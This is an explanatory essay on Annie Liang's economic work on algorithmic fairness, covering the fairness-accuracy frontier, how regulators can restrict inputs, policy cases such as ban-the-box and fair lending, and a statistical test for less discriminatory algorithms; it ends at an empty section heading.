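# What Annie Liang's economics implies for governing algorithmic decisions

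## How Liang's frontier judges a fairness rule

Annie Liang is an economic theorist at Northwestern University, with a tenured post in economics and a courtesy post in computer science. Liang studies what people and machines can learn from data, and what changes when someone restricts that data. After receiving a doctorate in economics from Harvard in 2016, Liang taught at the University of Pennsylvania and moved to Northwestern in 2021. Liang's plenary talk at a conference on economics and computation in Rome in July 2026 was titled "What Can Economic Theory Say About AI?", according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern Computer Science at EC'26* (2026).

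Two of Liang's papers matter most to a regulator. The central one, *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), written with Jay Lu, Xiaosheng Mu and Kyohei Okumura, is about how accurate and how fair an algorithm can be, given the information it runs on. It appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in May 2026. It first circulated as a working paper (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021), and the May 2024 revision, which already has the published title, contains the full proofs and data work. In the other paper, Liang, Eric Auerbach, Max Tabord-Meehan and Okumura develop a statistical test for an algorithm already in use.

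Both papers start from the concern that when banks, employers and courts use algorithms to guide decisions about people, those decisions can go wrong more often for one group than for another. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination, which Liu and Molinari (2024) define in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating a person differently because they belong to a protected class. Disparate impact means harming a protected class disproportionately, whatever the intent. A lender whose algorithm never sees an applicant's race may avoid a charge of disparate treatment and still have a disparate impact, because income or address can largely stand in for race.

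Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) explain in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that under US employment law, an employer can defend a selection procedure that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. The defence fails if another procedure would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Applying this test requires some account of which alternatives exist, and Liang's model supplies one.

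### The model

Each person has a set of inputs X, which the algorithm may use, and a true type Y, which the decision-maker wants to know but doesn't. Each person also has a group identity G, which is either Red or Blue. The algorithm takes X and returns a yes or a no. It may also randomise, for instance by approving half of all applicants with a certain record. Liang and colleagues give examples from several fields, and three of them bear directly on regulation. The last column shows what counts as a mistake in each example, using the simplest definition.

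| | Inputs X | True type Y | Group G | Decision | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Income, purchase history, past defaults | Creditworthy or not | Gender | Approve or refuse | Approving a defaulter; refusing someone who would repay |
| Hiring | Work history, résumé, references | Strong or weak applicant | Citizenship | Hire or reject | Hiring a weak applicant; rejecting a strong one |
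| Bail | Criminal record, psychological evaluation | High or low risk of reoffending | Race | Release or detain | Releasing a high-risk defendant; detaining a low-risk one |

A loss function ℓ(d, y) puts a number on the harm of making decision d about a person of type y. The simplest version assigns 1 to a wrong decision and 0 to a right one. The group error is the average loss within a group:

e_g = E[ℓ(D, Y) | G = g].

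With the simple loss function, e_r is the share of Red people for whom the algorithm makes the wrong decision, and e_b is the same share for Blue people. A court that thinks it worse to detain a harmless defendant than to release a dangerous one can assign a larger loss to the first mistake. The main results hold for any loss function.

Every algorithm can therefore be summarized by a pair of numbers, (e_r, e_b). Accuracy improves when both numbers fall, and fairness improves when the gap |e_r − e_b| shrinks. Critics object to this narrow idea of fairness, but it is close to the measures used in much of the computer science literature.

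### When one rule beats another

One error pair dominates another in the fairness-accuracy sense if Red's error, Blue's error and the gap between them are all no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates.

The definition is deliberately weak, so that regulators with very different values can accept it. A utilitarian regulator minimises the average error in the population. A Rawlsian one, after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the error of whichever group has the higher error. An egalitarian minimises the gap between the groups' errors, and uses the average error only to break ties.

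All of them choose a pair of errors on the frontier. Suppose a regulator has picked a pair that another pair dominates. In the dominating pair, neither error is higher and the gap is no larger. At least one error must be lower, because the gap can't change unless an error does. The population average is therefore lower, so the utilitarian should switch. The larger error is half the total of the two errors' sum and their gap. Since the sum is lower and the gap is no larger, the larger error is also lower, and the Rawlsian should switch too. The egalitarian should also switch, because the gap is no larger and the average is lower.

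Liang and colleagues show that a simple scoring formula picks out the whole frontier:

−γr·e_r − γb·e_b − γf·|e_r − e_b|

Here γr and γb, both positive, are the weights a regulator puts on each group's error, and γf, which is zero or more, is the weight on the gap. A utilitarian sets γr and γb to the groups' population shares and γf to zero. A Rawlsian sets all three to 1. Strict egalitarians do not fit the formula, because they would accept any loss of accuracy to narrow the gap even slightly, but some set of finite weights leads to the same outcome they choose. Varying the weights yields every point on the frontier and no others.

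### Balanced and skewed inputs

The frontier's shape depends on whether the inputs are group-skewed or group-balanced. The Red-optimal point is the pair of group errors produced by the algorithm that minimizes Red's error, and the Blue-optimal point is defined the same way for Blue. Inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error at both points, though the errors may tie at the other group's optimal point. For example, inputs are skewed towards Red if Red has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for Blue. All other inputs are group-balanced, which typically means that each group has a lower error than the other under its own best algorithm.

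An invented example, not Liang's, shows the balanced case. Applicants for a loan are either Red or Blue, and the lender sees only whether each has record A or record B. Half of each group has each record. Among applicants with record A, 90% of each group repay. Among those with record B, 70% of Red applicants repay, but 30% of Blue applicants do. The lender must use one rule for everybody. This is realistic because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lending decisions based on race or sex, and Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that the Act is usually read as also ruling out a separate model for each group.

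Approving the A applicants is best for both groups and contributes 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 to each group's error. The best decision for record B differs by group. Approving those applicants adds 0.15 to Red's error and 0.35 to Blue's, while refusing them adds 0.35 to Red's and 0.15 to Blue's. The Red-optimal rule approves everybody and yields (Red, Blue) errors of (0.20, 0.40), and the Blue-optimal rule approves only record A and yields (0.40, 0.20). Each group has the lower error under its own optimal rule, so the inputs are balanced.

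Suppose the lender currently approves everybody, and a regulator who dislikes the gap proposes a rule that yields (0.45, 0.45). The lender could comply by approving five in eight A applicants and half of B applicants at random. The rule would close the gap but leave both groups worse off. A regulator who compared only these two options might still adopt the proposal. With γr = γb = 1, the proposal scores −0.90 and the current rule scores −0.60 − 0.20γf, so the proposal scores higher when γf exceeds 1.5.

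But the lender can instead approve every A applicant and a random half of the B applicants, which yields (0.30, 0.30). The gap is again zero, and both errors are 0.15 lower than under the proposal. Since neither rule leaves a gap, the proposal is worse no matter how large the fairness weight γf is.

Suppose instead that 95% of Red and 65% of Blue applicants with record A repay, as do 5% of Red and 35% of Blue applicants with record B. Approving A and refusing B is now the best rule for both groups, with error rates of (0.05, 0.35) for Red and Blue. The record predicts repayment almost perfectly for Red applicants and much less well for Blue ones. These inputs are skewed towards Red, and no rule based on them can bring Blue's error below 0.35.

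Here the lender can narrow the gap only by making mistakes on purpose. It can do so by refusing A applicants, because each refusal adds three times as much to Red's error as to Blue's. If the lender refuses half of them, the errors become (0.275, 0.425) and the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.15. If it refuses everybody, the errors are (0.50, 0.50). That outcome is on the frontier, though it is hard to like, because the lender cannot close the gap with smaller errors. With γr = γb = 1, a regulator prefers refusing everybody to (0.05, 0.35) if γf is above 2, and otherwise does not intervene.

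### Theorem 1 and why it holds

Theorem 1 in *Algorithm Design* covers both situations in general. If the inputs are group-balanced, the fairness-accuracy frontier is the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable error pairs at which neither group's error can fall without the other's rising. If the inputs are skewed towards Red, the fairness-accuracy frontier runs along the edge of the achievable set from the Red-optimal point, through the Blue-optimal point, to the fairest achievable point. It contains the Pareto frontier and can extend beyond it. If the inputs are skewed towards Blue, the same holds with the groups swapped.

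The proof is mostly geometric. With Red's error on the horizontal axis and Blue's on the vertical one, the achievable pairs of errors form a convex set, since an algorithm can always randomise between two others. A pair in the interior cannot be on the frontier, because some other algorithm lowers both errors by the same small amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The frontier therefore lies on the set's lower-left edge.

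With balanced inputs, Red has the lower error on the stretch of this edge that runs past the Red-optimal point, away from the Blue-optimal one. For every pair of errors on that stretch, some algorithm keeps Red's error fixed and cuts Blue's slightly. This helps Blue and narrows the gap, so every pair there is worse than some other pair. The same argument rules out the stretch beyond the Blue-optimal point, leaving only the Pareto frontier between the two points.

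The second half of that argument fails when inputs are skewed towards Red. Beyond the Blue-optimal point, both errors rise, but Red's rises faster, so the gap shrinks. To beat a pair on this stretch, an alternative with no higher errors would have to cut Blue's error by at least as much as Red's, because otherwise the gap would widen. That alternative would lie below the edge, outside the achievable set.

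Liang and colleagues show that, when any algorithm is allowed, a regulator can trace the frontier by starting from the Red-optimal algorithm and switching its decisions one record at a time, beginning with the records where Blue gains most for each unit that Red loses. Once every record on which the groups disagree has been switched, the algorithm is Blue-optimal. The process ends there if the inputs are balanced, but if they are skewed it can continue into records where both groups agree on the right decision, so that every further switch is a mistake for both. Among these records, the regulator first switches those where the mistake hurts Red most relative to Blue, as with the A applicants whom the second lender refuses.

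Corollary 1 puts the result in a form a regulator can use. Provided the fairest achievable point differs from both group-optimal points, the inputs are group-skewed if and only if the frontier contains two pairs such that one has lower errors and the other has a smaller gap. (The proviso matters because the Blue-optimal point may already be the fairest one, and then there is nothing further to gain by raising both errors.)

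Liang and colleagues conclude that no preference over fairness and accuracy can justify a policy that makes decisions worse for both groups than they need to be when inputs are balanced, but that people may disagree about such a policy because they hold different values when inputs are skewed. As evidence that some people would accept a loss for everyone in exchange for more equality, they cite an experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal division of money even though another division left everybody better off.

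The paper leaves two implications for regulators unstated. Regulators should compare a proposal with the best available alternative as well as the status quo, since the bad proposal in the first loan example looks acceptable until someone finds (0.30, 0.30). Also, skewed inputs are necessary to justify a rule that raises both groups' errors, but they aren't sufficient. Even with skewed inputs, a poorly designed rule can lie well inside the achievable set, and then another rule would produce the same gap with fewer mistakes.

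The theorem still holds under several changes to the model. A regulator can measure fairness by the ratio of the two errors instead of the difference; the frontier then gets longer but keeps its shape. An employer with a fixed number of posts has a smaller achievable set, and Theorem 1 applies to it too. Liang and colleagues also extend the result to cases where fairness and accuracy call for different loss functions. In hiring, for example, fairness might mean similar hiring rates while accuracy means choosing suitable people. For more than two groups, they expect a similar result but do not prove one.

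### What makes inputs skewed

Noise is the most obvious source. If an input has the same meaning for both groups but predicts less well for one, every algorithm that uses it will tend to serve that group worse. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy in Algorithm Design* gives the example of past doctor visits. Few visits suggest that a wealthy patient is healthy, but a poor patient with few visits may be healthy or may have been unable to pay, so the count predicts the need for treatment less well for poor patients.

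An input that means different things for each group has the opposite effect. If record B predicts repayment in one group and default in the other, the groups want different rules, and each does better under its own. Fallah and colleagues compare the two effects precisely for a model that predicts an outcome with a straight-line formula, with error measured by squared distance. In each group, σ² measures the part of the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. The inputs are balanced if Red's σ² exceeds Blue's by no more than the extra error Blue gets under Red's best formula instead of its own, and likewise with the groups exchanged. When σ² is the same for both groups, the inputs are always balanced.

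This makes it hard to tell without data whether lending is skewed or balanced. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups, which suggests skew. But they also note that the link between an applicant's characteristics and default can differ across groups, which suggests balance.

### Two medical datasets

Liang and colleagues measured the property in two datasets that algorithmic fairness researchers often use. One comes from Obermeyer and colleagues, who in 2019 studied how a large academic hospital picked patients for an intensive care programme. It has 48,784 observations, and its inputs cover demographics, chronic illnesses, healthcare costs, biomarkers and medication. The algorithm predicts which patients will have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. The groups are Black and White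 patients.

Liang and colleagues found each group-optimal point by training a standard machine-learning model on one group's patients alone, then measuring its error rate on patients from both groups who were not in the training data. The algorithm trained on Black patients was wrong for 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of White patients. The algorithm trained on White patients was wrong for 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients. Both algorithms had lower error for White patients, so the inputs are skewed towards them, a result that a statistical test supports at the 5% level. When Liang and colleagues considered only linear algorithms, the frontier consisted mainly of the stretch along which both groups' errors rise as the gap between them narrows. A regulator who cares enough about that gap could therefore defend a rule that makes predictions worse for both groups.

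The reason for the skew is less certain. Liang and colleagues consider the frontier's shape consistent with inputs that predict illness better for White patients, but their figures also allow another explanation. A rule that predicts "not severely ill" for everyone is wrong about 6% of Black patients and 2% of White patients, so severe illness is about three times as common among the Black patients in these data. Some of the gap in errors probably reflects that difference in health, and better measurement would not remove it quickly.

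The other dataset, from Strack and colleagues (2014), has 101,766 observations of patients with diabetes. The algorithm predicts whether a patient will return to hospital after release, and the groups are women and men. All four errors are near 39%: 39.3% for women and 39.4% for men under the women's algorithm, and 39.3% for both under the men's. Errors are much higher than in the first dataset because nearly half of these patients do return, so predicting "no" for everybody would be wrong nearly half the time. Liang and colleagues classify the inputs as approximately balanced, although for unrestricted algorithms the evidence is significant only at the 10% level. There is almost no trade-off here, and treating women and men more equally would not justify a rule that made predictions worse for both.

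Both datasets are medical, and they give different results. Neither result carries over to loans, jobs or bail, and Liang and colleagues say that it may be hard to predict whether balance or skew is more typical. A regulator has to measure whether each set of inputs is balanced or skewed for each pair of groups.

That measurement is harder in lending and bail than it was in the hospital. As Liu and colleagues point out, a lender observes repayment only for the people it approved, and a court observes misconduct only for the defendants it released. Error rates computed from those people alone can misstate how well the algorithm does for everyone else. If a bank has turned down most Blue applicants with thin credit files, its records hold few of the outcomes a regulator needs to estimate Blue's error. The regulator must then either make assumptions about the missing outcomes or accept a range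 of possible frontiers.

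## What happens when a regulator restricts the inputs

The frontier describes what a regulator could achieve by choosing the algorithm, but banks, employers and courts usually choose their own, and many care about accuracy but not about the gap between groups. A regulator can often control the information those algorithms use, and the second half of *Algorithm Design* shows how much a regulator can achieve by doing so.

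Liang and colleagues model the interaction in two steps. First the regulator picks a garbling, which is any reduction of the information in the inputs. It can remove an input, as when a state stops employers from asking about criminal records. It can coarsen one, as administrators at UC Berkeley did in 1997 when they grouped applicants' LSAT scores into bands before passing them to the law school's admissions committee. Or it can add random noise, as the US Census Bureau does to protect privacy. The decision-maker then sees only the garbled inputs and picks the algorithm that minimises

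αr·e_r + αb·e_b

where αr and αb are positive weights that the regulator knows. If they equal the groups' population shares, the decision-maker simply wants as few mistakes as possible. A bank might use other weights if loans to one group earn it more.

### The limit on the regulator's power

A decision-maker can always ignore the inputs and treat everyone the same, so no garbling can raise the decision-maker's weighted error above e0, the weighted error from the better of the two blanket decisions (yes to all or no to all). Lemma 1 shows that the regulator can bring about any achievable pair of group errors within this limit, meaning any pair for which αr·e_r + αb·e_b is at most e0.

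The proof turns inputs into recommendations. Suppose a regulator wants a bank to use a particular algorithm. The regulator can run that algorithm itself and tell the bank only "approve" or "refuse" for each applicant. If the bank overrides every "refuse", it ends up approving everybody, and if it overrides every "approve", it refuses everybody. So the bank will follow the recommendations as long as they serve it at least as well as both blanket decisions. (The argument depends on there being only two decisions, and Liang and colleagues leave the case of three or more open.)

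In the second loan example, refusing half of the A applicants halves the gap between the groups. The regulator can get the lender to do this by relabelling a random half of the A records as B. If the groups are the same size, 40% of the applicants then labelled B would repay, so a lender that wants to avoid mistakes refuses them all.

Proposition 5 gives the conditions under which every regulator can reach their preferred point by controlling the inputs, just as they could by controlling the algorithm. Both group-optimal points must lie within the limit if the inputs are balanced, while the Red-optimal point and the fairest point must lie within it if the inputs are skewed towards Red.

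The two health datasets give different results, at least for linear algorithms and a decision-maker who wants the fewest mistakes. In the hospital data, no garbling can achieve the fairest point, so a regulator who cares enough about fairness cannot get their preferred outcome. Severe illness is so rare that predicting "not severely ill" for everyone makes few mistakes, and equal error rates would mean roughly twice as many mistakes about White patients as that prediction makes. In the diabetes data, predicting the same outcome for everyone does badly, so the decision-maker has much more to gain from the inputs, and every regulator in the class can reach their preferred point.

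### A ban, or noise for one group

Liang and colleagues give an example in which the best garbling is an outright ban. The Red and Blue groups are equally large, and half of each is creditworthy. The only input is a signal that is always right about Red applicants and right about 60% of Blue ones. The lender minimises total mistakes.

| What the regulator does | Red's error | Blue's error | Gap |
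|---|---|---|---|
| Bans the signal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Discloses the signal | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Discloses it, with noise added for Red only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the regulator can't use group identity, only the first two rows and mixtures of them are available. Any information about the signal helps Red more than Blue, so an egalitarian regulator bans the signal, as does anyone who uses the scoring formula with γr = γb = 1 and a fairness weight γf above 1.5.

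A regulator who can use group identity can do better than the ban by reversing the signal for a random 40% of Red applicants. The signal is then right 60% of the time for both groups, and the lender still follows it. The gap between the groups' errors is zero, as under the ban, but each group's error is 0.1 lower.

Group identity helps because it lets an algorithm set each group's error separately. Under Proposition 3, the achievable error pairs then form a rectangle, and the frontier is a straight line from the point where both groups have their lowest possible error to the fairest point. Along this line, the worse-off group keeps its lowest possible error, and the gap shrinks only because the better-off group's error rises. In the second loan example, the lender can close the gap at (0.35, 0.35) with separate rules, but only at (0.50, 0.50) with a single rule.

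Liang and colleagues estimated what separate linear algorithms for each group would achieve in the two health datasets. A utilitarian regulator would gain almost nothing, because the best algorithm barely differs between groups. A regulator who looks only at the gap between groups would gain nothing, because a single algorithm can already close it. An egalitarian who uses average error to break ties could still gain, if separate algorithms close the gap with fewer mistakes. The regulators who gain most want a smaller gap but also mind the extra mistakes. Liang and colleagues note that in the debate over race in medical algorithms, supporters of using race tend to argue from overall accuracy and opponents from inequality, yet in these data the choice has little effect on how well either aim can be met.

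### When a ban is worse for everyone

Proposition 6 gives a condition under which banning group identity as an input is worse for every regulator in the class. "Worse for every regulator" means that for any frontier point the regulator could induce under the ban, some garbling that uses group identity leads to a point that dominates it. This holds if the other inputs are strictly group-balanced, meaning that each group has strictly lower error than the other at its own optimal point. If both group-optimal points lie within the limit set by Lemma 1, strict balance is also necessary.

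In the first loan example, the inputs are strictly balanced. Using one rule for everybody gives errors of (0.20, 0.40), (0.40, 0.20) or a pair in between. A lender that knows each applicant's group can approve all the Red applicants and only the Blue applicants with record A, which gives (0.20, 0.20) and beats all of those pairs. In the second loan example, the inputs are skewed. A ban on using group identity doesn't hurt a utilitarian regulator there, because (0.05, 0.35) is the most accurate outcome with or without group identity, but it does hurt a regulator who wants a smaller gap between the groups' errors.

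Proposition 8 covers every other input. An input is decision-relevant if learning it can change the best decision for at least one person in each group. The proposition again assumes that both group-optimal points, now calculated without the extra input, lie within the limit. Under that assumption, banning a decision-relevant input is worse for every regulator in the class if the regulator may use group identity.

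Both propositions compare a ban with the best garbling available, so neither implies that decision-makers should get all the data. Full disclosure can be worse than a ban. If the lender in the table receives the signal and everyone's group identity in full, it still produces (0, 0.4), which an egalitarian likes less than (0.5, 0.5). Propositions 7 and 9 describe when full disclosure is best for regulators who use the scoring formula. If Red is the advantaged group and the fairest point lies within the limit, full disclosure is best as long as the weight on the gap is no larger than the weight on Red's error. If the weight on the gap is larger, the regulator should add noise to Red's information and leave Blue's intact.

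In practice, regulators often ban inputs but rarely use carefully calibrated noise. A regulator that can only ban an input or allow it in full can't rely on Proposition 6 or 8 to decide which to do.

The noise also raises a legal problem. In the example, a creditworthy Red applicant has a 40% chance of looking like a bad risk to the lender, while a Blue applicant with the same signal has no such chance. Liang and colleagues point out that the lender's algorithm may still be formally blind to group, and so not involve disparate treatment, even though the whole procedure gives otherwise identical people different chances. They leave open how the law should treat this. But the procedure as a whole seems to count as disparate treatment, because the regulator adds noise only to Red applicants' files before the lender sees them. If courts took that view, regulators would lose the option that makes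 a ban unnecessary in the example.

### Test scores after Students for Fair Admissions

US universities lost that option for race in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled out the use of race in admissions decisions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Liang and colleagues apply their results to whether a university should also drop test scores. They cite a 2020 report by the University of California's Academic Senate, which found that scores predict success at college for every demographic group it examined, even after accounting for school grades. Scores are therefore decision-relevant, so as long as a university may use group identity, dropping them is worse for every policymaker who can garble them flexibly. Without group identity, a policymaker who cares enough about fairness may prefer to drop scores, for the same reason that the egalitarian in the table bans the signal.

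Liang and colleagues conclude that the ruling may give some universities, but not all, a reason to ban test scores. Much depends on whether scores predict better for one group than for another. They cite evidence that SAT scores predict future grades better for high-income students than for low-income ones, but the pattern for race might be different. The model also leaves out unequal access to tests and policies that make tests optional. The University of California's decision doesn't test the prediction, since it stopped considering scores in 2021, before the ruling.

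### Ban-the-box

Ban-the-box rules stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Supporters hoped they would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. Some worried that employers who could no longer see records would instead use race to guess who had one.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after both places adopted such rules in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, the jobs were low-wage and entry-level, mostly at retail and restaurant chains. Agan and Starr sent the applications in pairs, one with a name that implied the applicant was Black and one with a name that implied he was White, and randomly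 varied whether each man had a felony conviction.

Employers that asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without. At companies that then removed the question, the racial gap grew. Before the rules, these companies called back 10.7% of Black applicants and 11.5% of White applicants, a difference that was not statistically significant. Afterwards they called back 10.4% and 14.8%, so White applicants went from being 7% more likely to get a callback to 43% more likely. White applicants with records gained a lot, Black applicants with records gained much less, and Black applicants without records were called back less often.

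The rules took away a decision-relevant input and left employers with a good idea of each applicant's race. Proposition 8 covers a similar situation, but the experiment doesn't test it because fictitious applicants have no true ability, so nobody can count the employers' mistakes. The employers also don't behave like Liang's decision-maker, who reads the data correctly. Agan and Starr found that employers overestimated how much felony rates differ by race. Employers also ignored whether an applicant had a high school diploma or a GED, the equivalency certificate, although that predicts a criminal record much better than race does.

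Studies of actual employment have reached different conclusions. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* describes one by Jennifer Doleac, who found that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees were less likely to have a job after the rules took effect, and one by Shoag and Veuger, who concluded that the rules help low-skilled Black workers but probably harm women. Even the effect on people with records is unclear. Econofact's *The Effects of ‘Ban the Box’ on the Employment of Black Men* cites research by Boston Fed economists, who found that a Massachusetts law lowered these people's employment by 2.4 percentage points. In *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, the National Employment Law Project objects to the whole line of argument, complaining that critics blame the reform for employers' discrimination.

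That objection is fair about who is to blame, but a regulator still has to predict what employers will do. Agan and Starr, in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, conclude that the policy is counterproductive for reducing racial disparity if governments adopt it alone, and suggest pairing it with better enforcement of discrimination law or tax credits for hiring people with records. Liang's model suggests another option, which is to coarsen the record, for example by showing employers only recent convictions that are relevant to the job. The experiment didn't test this, so whether it would narrow the racial gap is an open question.

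### Race and sex in lending

By Proposition 6, if a lender's other inputs are strictly balanced, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on using race or sex leaves every regulator in Liang's class worse off than the best garbling would. In the first loan example, the regulator could reach (0.20, 0.20) without adding noise, just by telling the lender each applicant's group. But the lender would then approve Red applicants with record B and refuse Blue applicants with the same record. Many people would say the Act exists to prevent this difference in treatment, which group errors don't measure.

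A ban may also protect people from prejudiced lenders. The main model leaves out prejudice because it assumes that the lender wants fewer mistakes for both groups. In an extension, Liang and colleagues show that revealing group identity can still be the best policy when the decision-maker is biased against one group, as long as the bias isn't too extreme.

Whether the ban worsens outcomes in a given market is partly an empirical question. The July 2025 version of Liu and Molinari's paper includes a statistical test of whether excluding group identity is optimal. In 2026, Liu and colleagues extended frontier estimation to data with missing outcomes and to other measures of fairness, such as equal approval rates.

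US policy is moving further away from using group identity. Special purpose credit programmes let lenders direct credit to historically underserved groups. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that prohibits or restricts targeting by characteristics such as race and sex in these programmes, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule practically eliminates for-profit programmes. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

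### When people respond to the data

*Algorithm Design* takes people's behaviour as given. A borrower repays or defaults, and the regulator decides only what the lender knows beforehand. But borrowers and workers may try harder, or less hard, depending on what others can already see about them. Liang and Madsen (2024), in *Data and incentives*, study this effect. Their main application is the labour market, where a person's outcome is

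Y = e + θ + ε

Here e is effort, θ is lasting quality and ε is temporary luck. Employers see Y and use it to forecast θ, and a higher forecast raises the worker's later pay. The worker therefore puts in more effort when Y has more influence on the forecast.

Liang and Madsen call an input an attribute if it is informative about θ, as creativity is, and a circumstance if it is informative about ε, as an illness is. Suppose that θ and ε are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. An extra unit of output then raises the forecast of θ by 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and effort changes in proportion to this figure. If employers learn an attribute that explains half the variance in θ, the figure falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3, because they already know much of what they would have learned from output. If they instead learn a circumstance that explains half the variance in ε, it rises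 to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3, because output is now a more accurate sign of quality.

Theorem 1 extends this beyond the normal case. Measuring an attribute lowers average effort and measuring a circumstance raises it, if good news about the measured input tends to go with good news about the unmeasured ones. Everyone's effort changes by the same amount if the new input leaves employers equally uncertain about everybody (Theorem 2). Otherwise, some people may work harder and others less hard.

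People who care a great deal about their reputation may work harder than is socially worthwhile, so less effort isn't always bad. Liang and Madsen show in Theorem 3 that measuring an attribute raises welfare only if people put enough weight on reputation, and that for some attributes no weight is enough. In their example, the attribute is how often workers move home. Most workers who move rarely are reliable, but the 5% who move most often vary widely in reliability. Once employers can see how often people move, effort falls by about half among the other 95% and rises fivefold among the frequent movers. Average effort falls, but it is spread so unevenly that the change is harmful however much workers care about reputation. The input is realistic, since the credit-scoring company ZestFinance has used how often borrowers move to predict whether they will repay.

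Two earlier drafts, both titled *Data and Incentives* (Liang and Madsen 2020, 2021), deal more directly with credit and insurance. The 2021 draft applies the distinction between attributes and circumstances to both markets and reaches the same conclusion about average effort. The 2020 draft uses a different model, in which an insurer learns about one driver from the records of similar drivers. This gives drivers less reason to drive carefully if they share a trait, such as a taste for extreme sports, and more reason if they share a circumstance, such as roadworks on the same commute.

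Liang and Madsen conclude that regulators should treat the two kinds of data differently and consider who gains and who loses. Their work also makes it harder to use the frontier to judge an input ban, because a ban that changes how many borrowers repay also changes the group errors. A frontier estimated from loans made before the ban may then no longer describe what a lender can achieve after it.

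## Testing whether a less discriminatory algorithm exists

A regulator who leaves the inputs alone can still challenge the algorithm a firm already uses. Under US disparate-impact law, such a challenge has up to three steps, which *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) sets out. First, the challenger shows a disparate impact, which courts have long had statistical methods to assess. The firm can then argue business necessity, meaning that it needs the algorithm to achieve a legitimate aim. If that defence succeeds, the outcome depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same aim.

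Accuracy and profit matter at the third step, because an alternative that predicts defaults badly doesn't serve a bank's interest in predicting them, however fair it is. The challenger therefore needs an algorithm that narrows the gap between the groups without worsening anything the bank may legitimately care about. Liu and Molinari point out that this amounts to showing that the existing algorithm is not on the fairness-accuracy frontier.

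### How the test works

The test compares algorithms on accuracy for Red, accuracy for Blue, and the gap between the groups. "Accuracy" can be any aim other than fairness, such as the share of correct decisions or the average profit per customer. Higher accuracy is better, whereas for group errors lower is better. The gap can use a different measure from accuracy, so a bank could measure accuracy by profit and fairness by approval rates.

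Write A_r and A_b for the two groups' accuracy and F for the gap. A new algorithm a1 improves on the existing one, a0, by the thresholds (Δr, Δb, Δf) if

A_r(a1) > (1 + Δr)·A_r(a0)

A_b(a1) > (1 + Δb)·A_b(a0)

F(a1) < (1 − Δf)·F(a0)

With all three thresholds at zero, any improvement counts, however small. Thresholds of (0, 0, 0.2) require the gap to shrink by more than a fifth, and (−0.01, −0.01, 0.2) allow accuracy to fall by up to 1% in exchange for that reduction. This flexibility is useful because US courts disagree about whether the size of a disparity matters. Auerbach and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of employment cases in which six federal appeals courts considered size, three opposed doing so and three had no clear precedent.

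The null hypothesis is that nobody can improve the existing algorithm by the chosen thresholds. The analyst tests it as follows:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Search the first part for a better algorithm, using any method.
3. Test on the second part whether the candidate beats the existing algorithm on all three measures. Each measure has its own p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing such a good result if there were no real improvement. The analyst keeps the largest of the three.
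4. Repeat with new random splits.
5. Take the median of the resulting p-values, and reject the null at significance level α only if the median is below α/2.

The analyst splits the data because a long search will usually find an algorithm that happens to suit the data used in the search. The second part of the data had no role in the search, so a lucky fit won't carry over to it. To get the p-values, the analyst resamples the second part many times with replacement and looks at how much the results vary. This method, called the bootstrap, avoids the need to work out a new formula for each definition of accuracy or fairness.

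The last step halves α to keep the probability of a false positive at or below α. If the existing algorithm can't be improved, then in a large sample each split has a chance of at most α/2 of producing a p-value below α/2, so on average at most that share of the splits will do so. The median falls below α/2 only when at least about half of the splits produce such a p-value. The probability of this is at most α, because otherwise the average share would be higher than α/2.

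The analyst can also limit which algorithms count as alternatives. A hospital programme may have a fixed number of places, and a lender may insist that a higher income never hurts an applicant. An alternative that ignored such limits would be useless to the firm and a poor basis for a court's finding.

### Why one split isn't enough

A complainant may want to find discrimination where there is none. With a single split, the p-value depends partly on luck, and an analyst can secretly try several splits and report the best one. If the splits were independent, an analyst testing at the 5% level would have a better than even chance of a false rejection after 14 tries. With seven splits, the median rule rejects only if at least four of the seven p-values fall below 0.025, which under the same assumption would happen by chance about once in 78,000 attempts.

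Real splits reuse the same data, so their results are correlated and the true contrast is smaller. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median rule is still harder to manipulate if there are enough splits and rerunning a single split is easy enough to tempt the analyst. They can't say how many splits are enough in general, but if the splits are independent, seven are enough at the 5% level.

The proof covers only one kind of manipulation, though. An analyst could also try several search methods, several definitions of fairness or several outcomes, and report whichever combination worked. Repeated splitting does not prevent this, so a court or regulator would have to make the analyst commit to those choices in advance.

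### The hospital's algorithm

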